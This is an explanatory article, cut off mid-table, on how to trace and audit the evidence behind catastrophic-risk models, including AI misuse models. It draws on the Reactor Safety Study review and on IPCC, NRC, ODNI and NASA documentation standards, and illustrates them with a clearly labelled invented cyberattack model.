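# Tracing and auditing the evidence in catastrophic-risk models

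## What a catastrophic-risk model claims and why its evidence must be traceable

A catastrophic-risk model is a structured estimate of how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do, usually for a disaster that has rarely or never happened. Nuclear engineers built the first full-scale one in the 1970s to estimate the danger from power reactors. Researchers now build such models for advanced AI. They try to estimate, for instance, how much damage criminals could do with AI in cyberattacks, or how likely AI is to help someone make a biological weapon.

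Regulation is one reason for the interest. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model their risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify what those methods are. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

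A catastrophic-risk model often produces a single, easily quoted figure. The figure is hard to check because it may depend on dozens of inputs, and each of those may come from an experiment, a database, an expert's judgment or no source at all. The result deserves belief only if readers can find out where each input came from.

### The parts of a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as a combination of two tasks. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of danger) to a harm. Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to what the scenario describes. The pairing goes back to the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by its scenario, likelihood and consequences.

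Engineers draw scenarios as trees. An event tree starts from one initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the unwanted failure and works backward, through AND and OR links, to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Trees are useful because there may be no record of the whole system failing, but there are records of pumps and valves failing, and engineers can use the tree to estimate from those records how likely the whole system is to fail.

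A model's parameters are the numbers it needs. For deliberate misuse of AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds: how many actors would try this type of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much damage a success does. The paper estimates each first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, as a baseline, and then for attackers who have AI. Uplift is the increase in success, speed or number of attempts that comes from using AI. A companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes "volume uplift" (more attacks), "efficacy uplift" (a better chance that each one works) and "target uplift" (larger and better defended victims).

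Murray and colleagues give each parameter a range instead of a single value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The output is an estimate such as "there is an X per cent chance of more than $Y of damage a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit. American aviation rules already set such a limit, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. A score on an AI capability test cannot be compared with a limit on harm because it is not measured in units of harm, so Touzet and colleagues class capability scores as inputs to a risk model.

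### An invented example

The model below, about criminal groups that attack companies' computer networks, is invented, as are its numbers. Its form follows the method of Murray and colleagues, but it uses single values instead of ranges to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
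| Step 1: enter the victim's network | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Step 2: take over key systems unnoticed | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Step 3: bring the victim's work to a halt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (the three steps multiplied) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Damage per success | $40 million | $40 million |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $960 million |

Without AI, 20 groups make 5 attempts each, or 100 a year. An attempt succeeds only if all three steps do, and the chance of each step assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, so the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05. That gives 5 successes a year at $40 million each, or $200 million of damage. With AI there are 200 attempts, 24 successes and $960 million of damage. Damage is 4.8 times the baseline because the number of attempts doubles and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 2.4 times as high.

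Because the model multiplies its parameters, an error in any one of them carries through to the result. Suppose that AI does not help with step 2, so the chance for that step stays at 0.25. Expected damage with AI then falls from $960 million to $600 million a year. That $360 million difference depends on a single cell of the table, and someone who hears only "4.8 times as much" cannot know which cell it is or what evidence supports it.

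### Claims, sources and warrants

A claim is any statement that the model relies on or concludes. "With AI, the chance of step 1 is 0.6" is a claim, and so is "expected damage is $960 million a year". The statement that AI leaves the damage per success at $40 million is also a claim, though it is easier to miss because the number doesn't change. The choice to use three steps, and these three in particular, is a claim too.

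A source is the document, dataset, experiment or person from which a piece of evidence comes. A claim also needs a warrant, the reason why the evidence supports it. For example, volunteers with an AI system might break into 6 of 10 practice networks in a laboratory test. Using that result to estimate a 0.6 chance of success against real companies requires an argument, such as that the practice networks have defences like those of real ones and that the volunteers are about as skilled as the criminals. Two modellers can cite the same test and disagree entirely about that argument. If neither writes it down, a reader can see that the number matches the cited test but can't see that the modellers disagree.

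An assumption is a claim that the model uses without evidence, whether or not anyone has stated it. Nuclear regulators use the word more broadly. *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) applies the word to any "decision or judgment" that goes into developing a model, and *NRC Defines Risk Terms in a New Glossary* (Nakoski, 2014) uses this entry as its example when introducing the glossary. The narrower meaning is more useful for checking a model because it separates judgments that have evidence from those that don't. An assumption in the narrow sense may still be reasonable, but readers can only judge whether it is if they know the model makes it.

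A model is traceable if a reader can follow any claim back to its sources and any source forward to the claims that use it. A reader who doubts a number can then check its sources, and if a source turns out to be wrong, can find everything that depended on it. An audit is a systematic check of a model's claims against their recorded support, done by someone other than the person who made them. The auditor has to establish what the existing risk estimate is based on, but does not have to produce a rival estimate.

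### Why outcomes cannot test the whole model

People trust most forecasting models because their past predictions proved accurate. An insurer can compare a model of flood damage with decades of flood records and discard it if it does badly. Jackson and colleagues observe that models of catastrophic AI risk cannot be checked this way, because the events have not occurred and records of near misses are poor. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the model against would defeat its purpose, which is to help people avoid one.

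Estimates can differ enormously when no outcome can correct them. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives several examples from the 1960s in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). One contractor put the chance of a major reactor accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation, while a second estimate from the same project ranged from one in a hundred million years to one in ten thousand trillion years. A few years later, the manufacturer General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. There was too little operating experience at the time to determine which estimates were right.

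An accident-free record is weak evidence that an accident is very rare. If a kind of accident has not happened in *N* years of operation, the highest yearly rate compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*N*. By 1978 the largest American commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. That record rules out a rate much above one in 100 per reactor per year, but it is too short to test the official estimate at the time, which was one in 20,000. Lowering the upper limit to that estimate would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years with 100 reactors running.

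The invented cyberattack model is easier to test than this because it predicts several successful attacks every year, but only its baseline is easy to compare with experience. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software weaknesses usually do not record whether AI was involved, and that attacks made without AI will become harder to identify as AI use spreads. A forecast for an AI system that has not been released yet has no outcomes to check it against.

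Reviewers can examine the model's parameters, checking some against records of component failures and others against experiments that compare people working with and without an AI system. Sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies one input at a time, shows which parameters matter enough to check. Jackson and colleagues regard tracking each parameter's assumptions, evidence and confidence level as more tractable than validating the whole model. This tracking also shows the model's maintainers what to revisit when new information arrives.

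Murray and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind of review. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with their rationales, after falsifying three of the numbers and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. One expert and three planted errors prove little about how often reviewers catch mistakes, but the set-up is instructive because the expert could challenge the reasoning as well as the number.

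### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The nuclear industry learned what happens when reviewers cannot trace a model's evidence. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, but it could not put a proper probability on such an accident. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the figures for years. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study that would supply the missing probabilities. According to Wellock, the Commission's own adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

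The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, took sixty people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across the 100 reactors expected by 1980. They gave the uncertainty in their probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. The executive summary compared these risks with those of car crashes, hurricanes and meteorites, and the comparison strongly favored reactors.

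The study drew fierce criticism. After Morris Udall, chair of the responsible committee in the House of Representatives, wrote to express misgivings, the NRC appointed a seven-member review group in July 1977, led by Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara. Its members included past critics and defenders of the study. The group published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

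The group judged the method of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, though one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that it could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. The group could not say whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low, because the study erred in both directions and the group had no means of weighing the errors against each other. Some of the study's choices made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, it gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident. Other choices made reactors look safer, including a weak treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems together. The group was certain only that the error bands were too narrow, and could not say by how much. The data were thin, the statistics were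 poor, and the study had not carried uncertainties consistently through the calculation.

The group also called the study "inscrutable", and gave its reasons in a section of the review headed "Format and Scrutability". The study was nearly a foot thick, with a main report of about 150 pages, a separate summary and eleven appendices. Its pages were not numbered in one sequence, and it had no index. Each member of the group had tried to find out exactly how the study treated a particular subject, and had gone from the main report to one appendix and then another without finding a definitive answer. The group thought a serious colleague who wants to understand the technical basis of a statement, or to reproduce a calculation, should be able to do so "without undue hardship".

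Lewis and colleagues held that when readers cannot trace a calculation, other specialists have no reason for confidence in it, although this does not show that the calculation is faulty. The group considered specialists' scrutiny the best assurance that such complex work could have. The harm extended beyond specialists, because the executive summary, by far the most widely read part of the study, was in the group's view soothing in tone and a poor description of the contents. Most readers therefore saw the reassuring comparisons without the uncertainty, and those who looked for the basis of the comparisons got lost.

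The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. In a policy statement, it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Stephen Lewis (1979), a staff lawyer and not the chairman of the review, later sent the statement to the parties in a licensing case. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, instructed the staff to distribute WASH-1400 only with the review and the policy statement attached.

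In October 1978 the NRC's head of operations asked which regulatory decisions had relied on WASH-1400. Nobody had kept a list of the study's uses, so the staff spent about six weeks searching their files and questioning one another. They found many mentions, few cases in which the study had played a substantive part, and three that needed reconsidering. In one of the three, the staff had used the study's core-melt probability as the benchmark for a proposed safety target. Harold Denton, who reported the results, believed that the search had found every important licensing action but could not promise that it had found every document.

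The study's reputation recovered quickly. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened two months after the policy statement, and Wellock credits WASH-1400 with identifying beforehand the weaknesses that led to it. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had preoccupied regulators. According to the NRC's *Description of Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the approach now plays a major role in how the agency regulates. The accident matched the study's account of what tends to go wrong, but one accident could do little to confirm the figure of one in 20,000.

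### What an audit looks for

An auditor who opens the record behind a model is looking mainly for three faults, and the invented model could contain all of them.

A source can fail to support its claim. Suppose the record supports the 0.6 in step 1 by citing a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on which an AI system solved 60 per cent of the hacking puzzles. The source is real and the figures match, but the benchmark measures the share of puzzles solved, while step 1 estimates the chance of entering a defended company's network. Without a warrant connecting the two, it is a coincidence that the numbers match.

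Another is the unsupported assumption that AI does not change the damage per success, which the model keeps at $40 million. That may be right, but Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider whether AI would also change the harm, for instance by letting criminals demand larger ransoms. If AI raised the damage by half, the total with AI would be $1.44 billion instead of $960 million. Readers can easily miss this assumption because the number is the same in both columns.

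The last fault is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the rise from 20 groups to 25 rests on a security company's report, a government bulletin and a newspaper article, and the bulletin and the article both took their figure from the company. The record lists three sources that agree, but there is really only one, and a modeller who treats them as independent will put too narrow a range around the 25. Lewis and colleagues found a similar fault in WASH-1400, where an appendix referred them to two passages that turned out to be identical. Each entry in such a record can be accurate on its own, so an auditor can find the repetition only by tracing the sources back to their common origin.

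## Choosing a standard of traceability

Climate science, nuclear power, intelligence analysis and spaceflight all have written rules for recording the evidence behind uncertain estimates. The rules differ in how far back a record must trace the evidence, who checks the record and what happens when it is inadequate. Laws on advanced AI are newer and deal mostly with what developers disclose about their risk assessments, and much less with how developers source the numbers in those assessments. AI risk modelers therefore have to choose a standard, and the right choice depends mainly on what people will do with the model's results.

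The climate rules come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2010 an independent review examined the panel's procedures after an error about Himalayan glaciers was found in one of its reports. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) took up the review's main recommendations in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They tell authors to give a "traceable account" of each key finding, which describes in the chapter how they evaluated the evidence and its level of agreement.

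Nuclear plant owners use probabilistic risk assessments, the successors of the Reactor Safety Study, to justify changes to their licences. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) issued the standard for these assessments in 2009. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, endorses that standard with exceptions and clarifications. The guide applies to light-water reactors, the ordinary commercial type. In August 2026 the NRC reissued a trial version for other designs, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026).

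The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and governs their written analysis through two directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers reasoning and uncertainty, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citation. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists both, along with a supplement from December 2024. According to Federal News Network, the supplement standardises how agencies cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI.

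NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024) is NASA's standard for models and simulations in spaceflight. It covers every model that supports a critical decision, which NASA defines as a decision that may significantly affect human safety or mission success.

### How far back the record reaches

An IPCC traceable account begins with a finding and explains how the authors judged the research behind it. They rate the evidence "limited", "medium" or "robust" based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the degree of agreement "low", "medium" or "high". They may use the two ratings to derive a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The account can also explain how they reconciled conflicting lines of evidence. A reader learns how experts weighed the literature, but the guidance has no rule for tying a particular figure to a particular paper.

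Directive 206 sets sourcing rules for individual statements. ODNI requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or "a specific aspect of analysis" depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, title, date and page, and an identifier readers can use to find it. Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. In the invented cyberattack model, a government bulletin and a newspaper article both repeat a security company's figure, so an analyst would have to cite the company.

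The directive also covers warrants, though it doesn't use the word. The analyst must explain a source's relevance in the text if it would not be clear to a reader who looked up the source. A "source descriptor" reports anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, its possible bias or the expertise of the people behind it. ODNI also strongly encourages a statement on the sources as a whole, saying which matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

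In nuclear practice, the record has to support the whole calculation. The NRC expects documentation that lets others easily reproduce and justify the results, with sources that are "referenced and retrievable". Plant owners also record interim results so that a reviewer can follow the calculation from stage to stage. Modellers must also estimate each probability consistently with the definition of the event it represents. A benchmark score used as the probability of entering a company's network would fail this requirement, even if it were perfectly cited.

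NASA traces data further back than the others, through a record it calls a "pedigree", which runs from the data's source through all transmission, storage and processing to the final form. Unlike a citation, which identifies the report in which a number appeared, a pedigree also covers what happened to the data before and after that report, including corrections, exclusions and unit conversions. NASA also requires developers to keep the data sets and supporting software, partly so that others can re-create the model. A companion handbook, NASA (2026), has a section on pedigree and provenance.

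### Assumptions

All four fields require or advise modellers to state their assumptions, but they differ on which assumptions deserve the most work. Under Directive 203, analysts state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and they explain what would follow if it were wrong. NASA requires a record of a model's assumptions and simplifications, the reasons for them, and their consequences for the model's intended use.

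Under the nuclear rules, modellers document and justify their assumptions, then identify the "key" ones for the decision at hand. Under the guide, a source of uncertainty is key if the choice of method or model changes the risk results enough to influence the decision. Modellers test key assumptions by varying them, singly and in logical combinations. NRC's *NUREG-1855, Revision 1* gives separate guidance on treating such uncertainties.

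Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to consider evaluating cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another, because an author may be nearly certain that *B* would follow from *A* and still doubt that *A* will happen. The steps of an attack model depend on one another in the same way.

### Who checks, and what follows a failure

The nuclear system has the strictest checks. Peer reviewers compare the assessment with the ASME/ANS standard, judge whether the modellers applied their methods correctly, and may walk through the plant to confirm that the model matches it. Reviewers must have experience in the kind of work under review, and they may not review work that they or their current supervisor performed or supervised.

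An assessment can meet a technical requirement despite an isolated slip, but not despite a systematic omission. In either case, the owner must correct the problem or show that it is irrelevant to the decision, and document which they did. An owner who applies to the NRC with a requirement still unmet must justify the gap, usually with a sensitivity study showing that the important accident paths stay the same. The rules are stricter for a newly developed method. The owner may not rely on it in a licensing application while a reviewer's finding against it remains open, unless the NRC accepts the method.

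Compliance with the guide is voluntary, and owners may propose another approach if it gives the NRC a sufficient basis for its decision. Owners who comply benefit because NRC staff can then skip an in-depth review of the underlying model and concentrate on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. However, regulations require holders of a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a reactor, to maintain a risk assessment and upgrade it every four years.

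Intelligence agencies check a selection of finished work. Each agency runs its own evaluation programme, and ODNI conducts periodic reviews across agencies and reports its findings to Congress. The results are used in training. An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can complain to an ombuds, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. In a crisis, an agency may issue a product without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. Agencies remove sourcing from products they release to the public, so outside readers cannot check those products. Florida deals with a similar conflict between confidentiality and outside checking of private hurricane models by sending auditors to the modellers.

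At NASA, whoever is responsible for a model must give a reason for any requirement the model does not meet. A designated Technical Authority and the project's managers decide how formal the process should be. NASA's standard requires a record of any technical review that takes place, but it does not require reviews. The IPCC relies on Review Editors to help keep authors' use of the confidence and likelihood terms consistent. Its guidance sets no penalty for authors who leave out a traceable account.

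### One number under four standards

Suppose the 0.6 for step 1 of the invented model (entering the victim's network with AI) is based on the test in which volunteers broke into 6 of 10 practice networks, but the modellers recorded only "0.6, laboratory test". This entry would fail all four standards, and each would require different additions.

An IPCC author team would describe the test and rate the evidence, probably as "limited", since there is only one small experiment. Team members could first write down their judgments separately, as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest, to avoid drifting towards a confident consensus. If they disagreed about whether practice networks resemble real ones, they would report limited evidence and low agreement, without a probability. The guidance allows a probability without a stated level of confidence only when confidence is high or very high. Such a report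 would represent the evidence honestly, but modellers who multiply probabilities need a number for step 1. They would have to keep the 0.6, openly labelled as an assumption, or replace it with a wide range.

Under the nuclear rules, the modellers would cite the test report, show the calculation and justify the assumption that real networks are about as easy to enter as the practice ones. They would also check that the test measured step 1 as the model defines it, which it did not if the volunteers started with a working password. Ten trials leave a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.88, so expected damage could be anywhere from about $420 million to $1.4 billion a year. Suppose a regulator will restrict the AI system if expected damage exceeds $500 million. Expected damage reaches that limit when the chance of step 1 is about 0.31, which is inside the interval. The assumption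 is therefore key, and an independent reviewer with experience of breaking into networks would have to assess it.

An intelligence analyst would write an endnote identifying the laboratory, the report, its date and the page. In the descriptor, the analyst would mention the small number of networks and, if the AI system's developer paid for the test, the developer's interest in the result. In the text, the analyst would explain why a test with volunteers is evidence about criminals, and what would change if the comparison failed. If the analyst put the probability into words, 0.6 would be "likely", which ODNI defines as 55 to 80 per cent. On the IPCC's scale, 0.6 is "about as likely as not", which covers 33 to 66 per cent, so a modeller who borrows from both fields should keep the number next to the word.

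Under NASA's rules, the modellers would check the test logs. Suppose the laboratory had tried 12 networks and dropped two because the software crashed before the volunteers got in. Counting those two as failures gives 6 of 12, or 0.5, and expected damage falls from $960 million to $800 million. Excluding them may have been right, but someone has to decide that, and a modeller who checked only that the report gives "6 of 10" would not learn that any networks had been dropped. Because a practice network is a simulation of a real one, its builders would also record its permissible uses under NASA's standard, and the modellers would compare their own use with that list. For example, networks built to rank AI systems may be unsuitable for estimating how often criminals succeed.

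### What AI law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a Safety and Security chapter for the most advanced models, and Measure 3.3 of that chapter calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues note that the code requires signatories to model and estimate risks, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet duties under the AI Act that have applied since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk and a report on each model. The report gives the results of their risk modelling and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

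California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers an indirect reason to keep evidence for what they publish. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that bring it close to California's law. It will take effect on January 1, 2027.

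All three operate at the level of the company or the AI model. None has an equivalent of Directive 206's endnotes or NASA's data pedigree, so a developer could publish a compliant summary that doesn't let readers trace a figure such as the 0.6 to its source. Jackson and colleagues find that the EU code is vague about methods, as are SB 53 and the safety commitments that 16 AI developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

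Industry standards have not filled the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing international standards on AI risk mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks. The review leaves out recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable. Some researchers have borrowed from nuclear practice. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts AI risks into bands and documents the assumptions and uncertainty behind each estimate, but no law requires developers to use it.

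| Standard and its force | What the record traces | What the record contains | Who checks | If the record falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC guidance (advice to authors) | Key findings to the authors' evaluation of the evidence | Type, amount, quality and consistency of evidence; degree of agreement | Review Editors, for consistent use of terms | No sanction in the guidance |
| ASME/ANS standard with Guide 1.200 (voluntary route to NRC acceptance) | Results to sources, through interim calculations | Sources, methods, assumptions, uncertainties, peer-review results | Independent peer reviewers, then NRC staff | Owner corrects the model or justifies the gap |
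| Directive 203 (binding on US intelligence agencies) | Major judgments to sources, assumptions and reasoning | Source quality, uncertainty, pivotal assumptions, alternatives | Agency evaluators, ODNI, ombuds | Lessons go into training; an ombuds may open an inquiry |
| Directive 206 (binding on US intelligence agencies) | Each dependent statement to its most original usable source | Endnotes, source descriptors, preferably a summary of sources | ODNI monitors agencies | Late sourcing within 30 days; exemptions on written request |
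| NASA-STD-7009B (required for models behind critical decisions) | Data in final form back to their origin | Pedigree, data sets, assumptions, limits, permissible uses, defects | Project managers and Technical Authority | Responsible person explains the unmet requirement |
| EU code (voluntary; supports compliance with the AI Act) | No rule for single claims | Framework and a report on each model | Commission's AI Office | Commission can enforce the Act |
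| California's SB 53 (law since January 2026) | No rule for single claims | Public framework and summaries of risk assessments | State attorney general | Civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | No rule for single claims | Duties close to California's | State authorities | Civil penalties |

### Matching the record to the use

A model used to set a threshold needs strict sourcing. If a regulator will restrict an AI system above $500 million of expected damage a year, one badly supported parameter can reverse the decision, and whoever the decision hurts will want to see the evidence. For such a model, Directive 206's endnotes are a sensible minimum for every parameter. The nuclear rules add testing of key assumptions and review by independent experts. NASA's pedigree is worth the effort wherever a number comes from processed data. The IPCC's approach suits findings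 that rest on a large and divided literature, but it is too loose to use alone for checking a calculation.

An exploratory model might be built to find out which steps of an attack deserve study. Its builders may change the numbers every week, and full records would slow them down without protecting anyone. For each number, a light record can give a source or the word "assumption", a sentence on why the source applies, and a date. Established standards also allow for different levels of strictness. ODNI applies its analytic standards according to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, and NASA lets managers decide whether to cover models that support no critical decision.

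How strict the standard is should depend on the decision being made, even where a field has a settled idea of good practice. In an example from the NRC, risk assessments normally leave out pipe failures, which is acceptable for most purposes, but an owner who wants to change how the plant inspects its pipes has to include those failures.

Light records are risky because a number from an exploratory model can later be used in a decision without anyone improving its record. NASA's standard guards against this by requiring a record of each model's intended and permissible uses, against which people assess any new use. An exploratory AI risk model could include a similar statement, such as "for comparing attack steps; not for setting limits". Anyone who later wanted to use the model to set a limit would first have to bring its records up to the stricter standard.

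Even in a threshold-setting model, some parameters need more work than others. If AI attracts no new criminal groups, so that their number stays at 20 instead of rising to 25, expected damage falls to $768 million. If AI instead gives no help with step 2, it falls to $600 million. Both figures are still over the $500 million limit. But if both assumptions are wrong, expected damage is $480 million and the decision changes. Testing each assumption alone could therefore lead a modeller to conclude that neither needs a full record. This is why the nuclear rules call for testing assumptions in combination, and a modeller should do so before deciding where a light record is enough.

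### The paperwork objection

Rules about documentation may reward paperwork more than good estimates. An inspector can see at once whether someone has filled in a field, but needs time and expertise to judge whether the entry is sound. Inspectors may then pass or fail modellers on the length of their files rather than the quality of their estimates. Long records can also fail to make an analysis traceable. The Reactor Safety Study was nearly a foot thick, and Lewis and colleagues still could not find out how it had treated particular subjects.

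These standards already address some of this. ODNI tells analysts to avoid "exhaustive source listings" and bars them from adding background references merely to show how widely they searched. Directive 203 warns against boilerplate when analysts explain how a judgment has changed. NASA accepts a pointer to an existing document in place of a new one if the pointer gives the exact location of the required details. These rules limit the amount of paperwork, but they cannot ensure that an entry is true.

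Nobody can check an estimate's support without a record of it, so the remedy for empty paperwork is to change what inspectors look at. An inspector can pick a few important claims, try to trace them to their sources, and redo the calculation from there. Even a long file will fail this test if the sources do not support the number. Nuclear peer review already works partly this way, since reviewers check whether the modellers applied their methods correctly and compare the model with the plant itself. The objection about paperwork still applies to any regime in which officials only confirm that a document exists, and a duty to publish a framework or a summary could easily become such a regime.

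Inspectors also have to accept entries such as "no evidence; our assumption". Many of NASA's requirements require only a record of whether someone carried out an activity, so "not done" can be a proper entry. If inspectors penalise such entries, modellers will attach weak or irrelevant sources instead, and unsupported claims will be harder to find than if nobody had asked for sources.

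## Linking each claim and number to its support

Inspectors can trace a claim to its source only if the modellers recorded the connection. They can record it in an evidence register, a table or database that lists every claim in the model with its support, warrant and history. A spreadsheet is enough for a small model. Most of the effort goes into deciding what counts as one claim and explaining why a source supports it.

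### Building the register

Modellers start by splitting the model into single claims that a reader could doubt separately. "Twenty groups make 100 attempts a year" is too coarse, because the number of groups could be right and the number of attempts wrong. The table for the invented cyberattack model contains 16 numbers, of which 12 are parameter values and 4 are results. The statement that damage is 4.8 times the baseline and the choice of three steps are two further claims, so the register needs at least 18 entries.

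Each claim then gets a permanent identifier, such as C-06, that is never reused. An identifier that includes the value or step number, such as "step1-0.6", becomes misleading when someone revises the value or adds a step.

The modellers next classify the support, since a measurement and an expert's opinion need different justifications. They then write the warrant by completing the sentence "this source supports this claim because ...". A useful warrant contains a condition that could turn out to be false, such as "the practice networks had the defences that companies of this size usually have". Nobody could check a warrant like "the test is relevant", because it contains no such condition. If the condition is in doubt, the modellers give it its own entry as a claim.

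The modellers then record which page, table or row of the source they used, and link to an archived copy of the version they read. *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard vocabulary for describing where data come from, treats the BBC News home page of 3 April 2012 and the home page of the next day as two different things because their contents differed. A web address alone would lead a reader to whatever is on the page today. Modellers can save a copy and record its hash, a short code computed from the file that comes out different if anyone alters the file.

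Finally, they record who decided to use the value and when. If someone later changes the value, the old entry stays in the register with an end date and a pointer to its replacement. A reader of last year's report can then still find out where its numbers came from.

### Kinds of support

A direct measurement is a measurement of the quantity the model needs, made in the setting the model describes. An example would be a police database that counts attacks by the criminal groups in the model. The warrant for using its count mainly concerns what the police treated as an attempt and which attempts they never heard about.

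A transferred measurement comes from a setting other than the one being modelled, and the people, place or date may differ. The test in which volunteers broke into 6 of 10 practice networks is an example, because the model is about criminals attacking real companies. Evidence about uplift is often transferred, since researchers cannot run the experiment on real victims. In the warrant, the modellers have to explain why the differences do not matter or how they adjusted for them.

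An expert estimate comes from people who answered a defined question, and its entry links to the record of the elicitation. A modeller's own hunch is not an expert estimate, even if the modeller is an expert, because a reader would have no record to check.

A derivation follows from other entries by calculation or argument. Its source is the formula together with the identifiers of the inputs.

A bare assumption is a claim with no evidence behind it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, count any claim asserted as true without justification as an assumption. In engineering practice, the label usually also implies a deliberate choice. Marking a claim as a "bare assumption" means that someone decided to go ahead without evidence, whereas an empty source cell might mean that nobody has looked for any.

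The categories are not a ranking, since a direct measurement from three incidents may be less informative than the judgment of people who have investigated hundreds. Each label applies to the link between a source and a claim, so a claim with two kinds of support has two labelled links.

### Six entries for the example model

The entries below are invented, like the model. Sources have identifiers beginning with D, and each refers to a saved copy.

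| Entry and claim | Support | Source and place | Warrant | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-03: without AI, a group makes 5 attempts a year | Direct measurement | D-1, police attack database, 2025 edition, table 4: 300 attempts by 20 groups in 3 years | Victims must report every attempt, and investigators record whether the attackers used AI | Modeller A, 2 March 2026 |
| C-05: without AI, the chance of step 1 is 0.4 | Transferred measurement | D-2, laboratory report, version 2, page 14, table 3: volunteers without AI entered 4 of 10 practice networks | The networks copy the defences of companies that these groups attack, and the volunteers are about as skilled as the criminals | Modeller A, 2 March 2026 |
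| C-06: with AI, the chance of step 1 is 0.6 | Transferred measurement | D-2, same table: volunteers with AI entered 6 of 10 | As for C-05; also, criminals can obtain an AI system as capable as the one in the test | Modeller A, 2 March 2026 |
| C-08: with AI, the chance of step 2 is 0.4 | Expert estimate | D-3, elicitation record, question 4: median of five experts, who had read D-2 | The experts investigate attacks of this type, and the question defined step 2 as the model does | Modeller B, 9 March 2026 |
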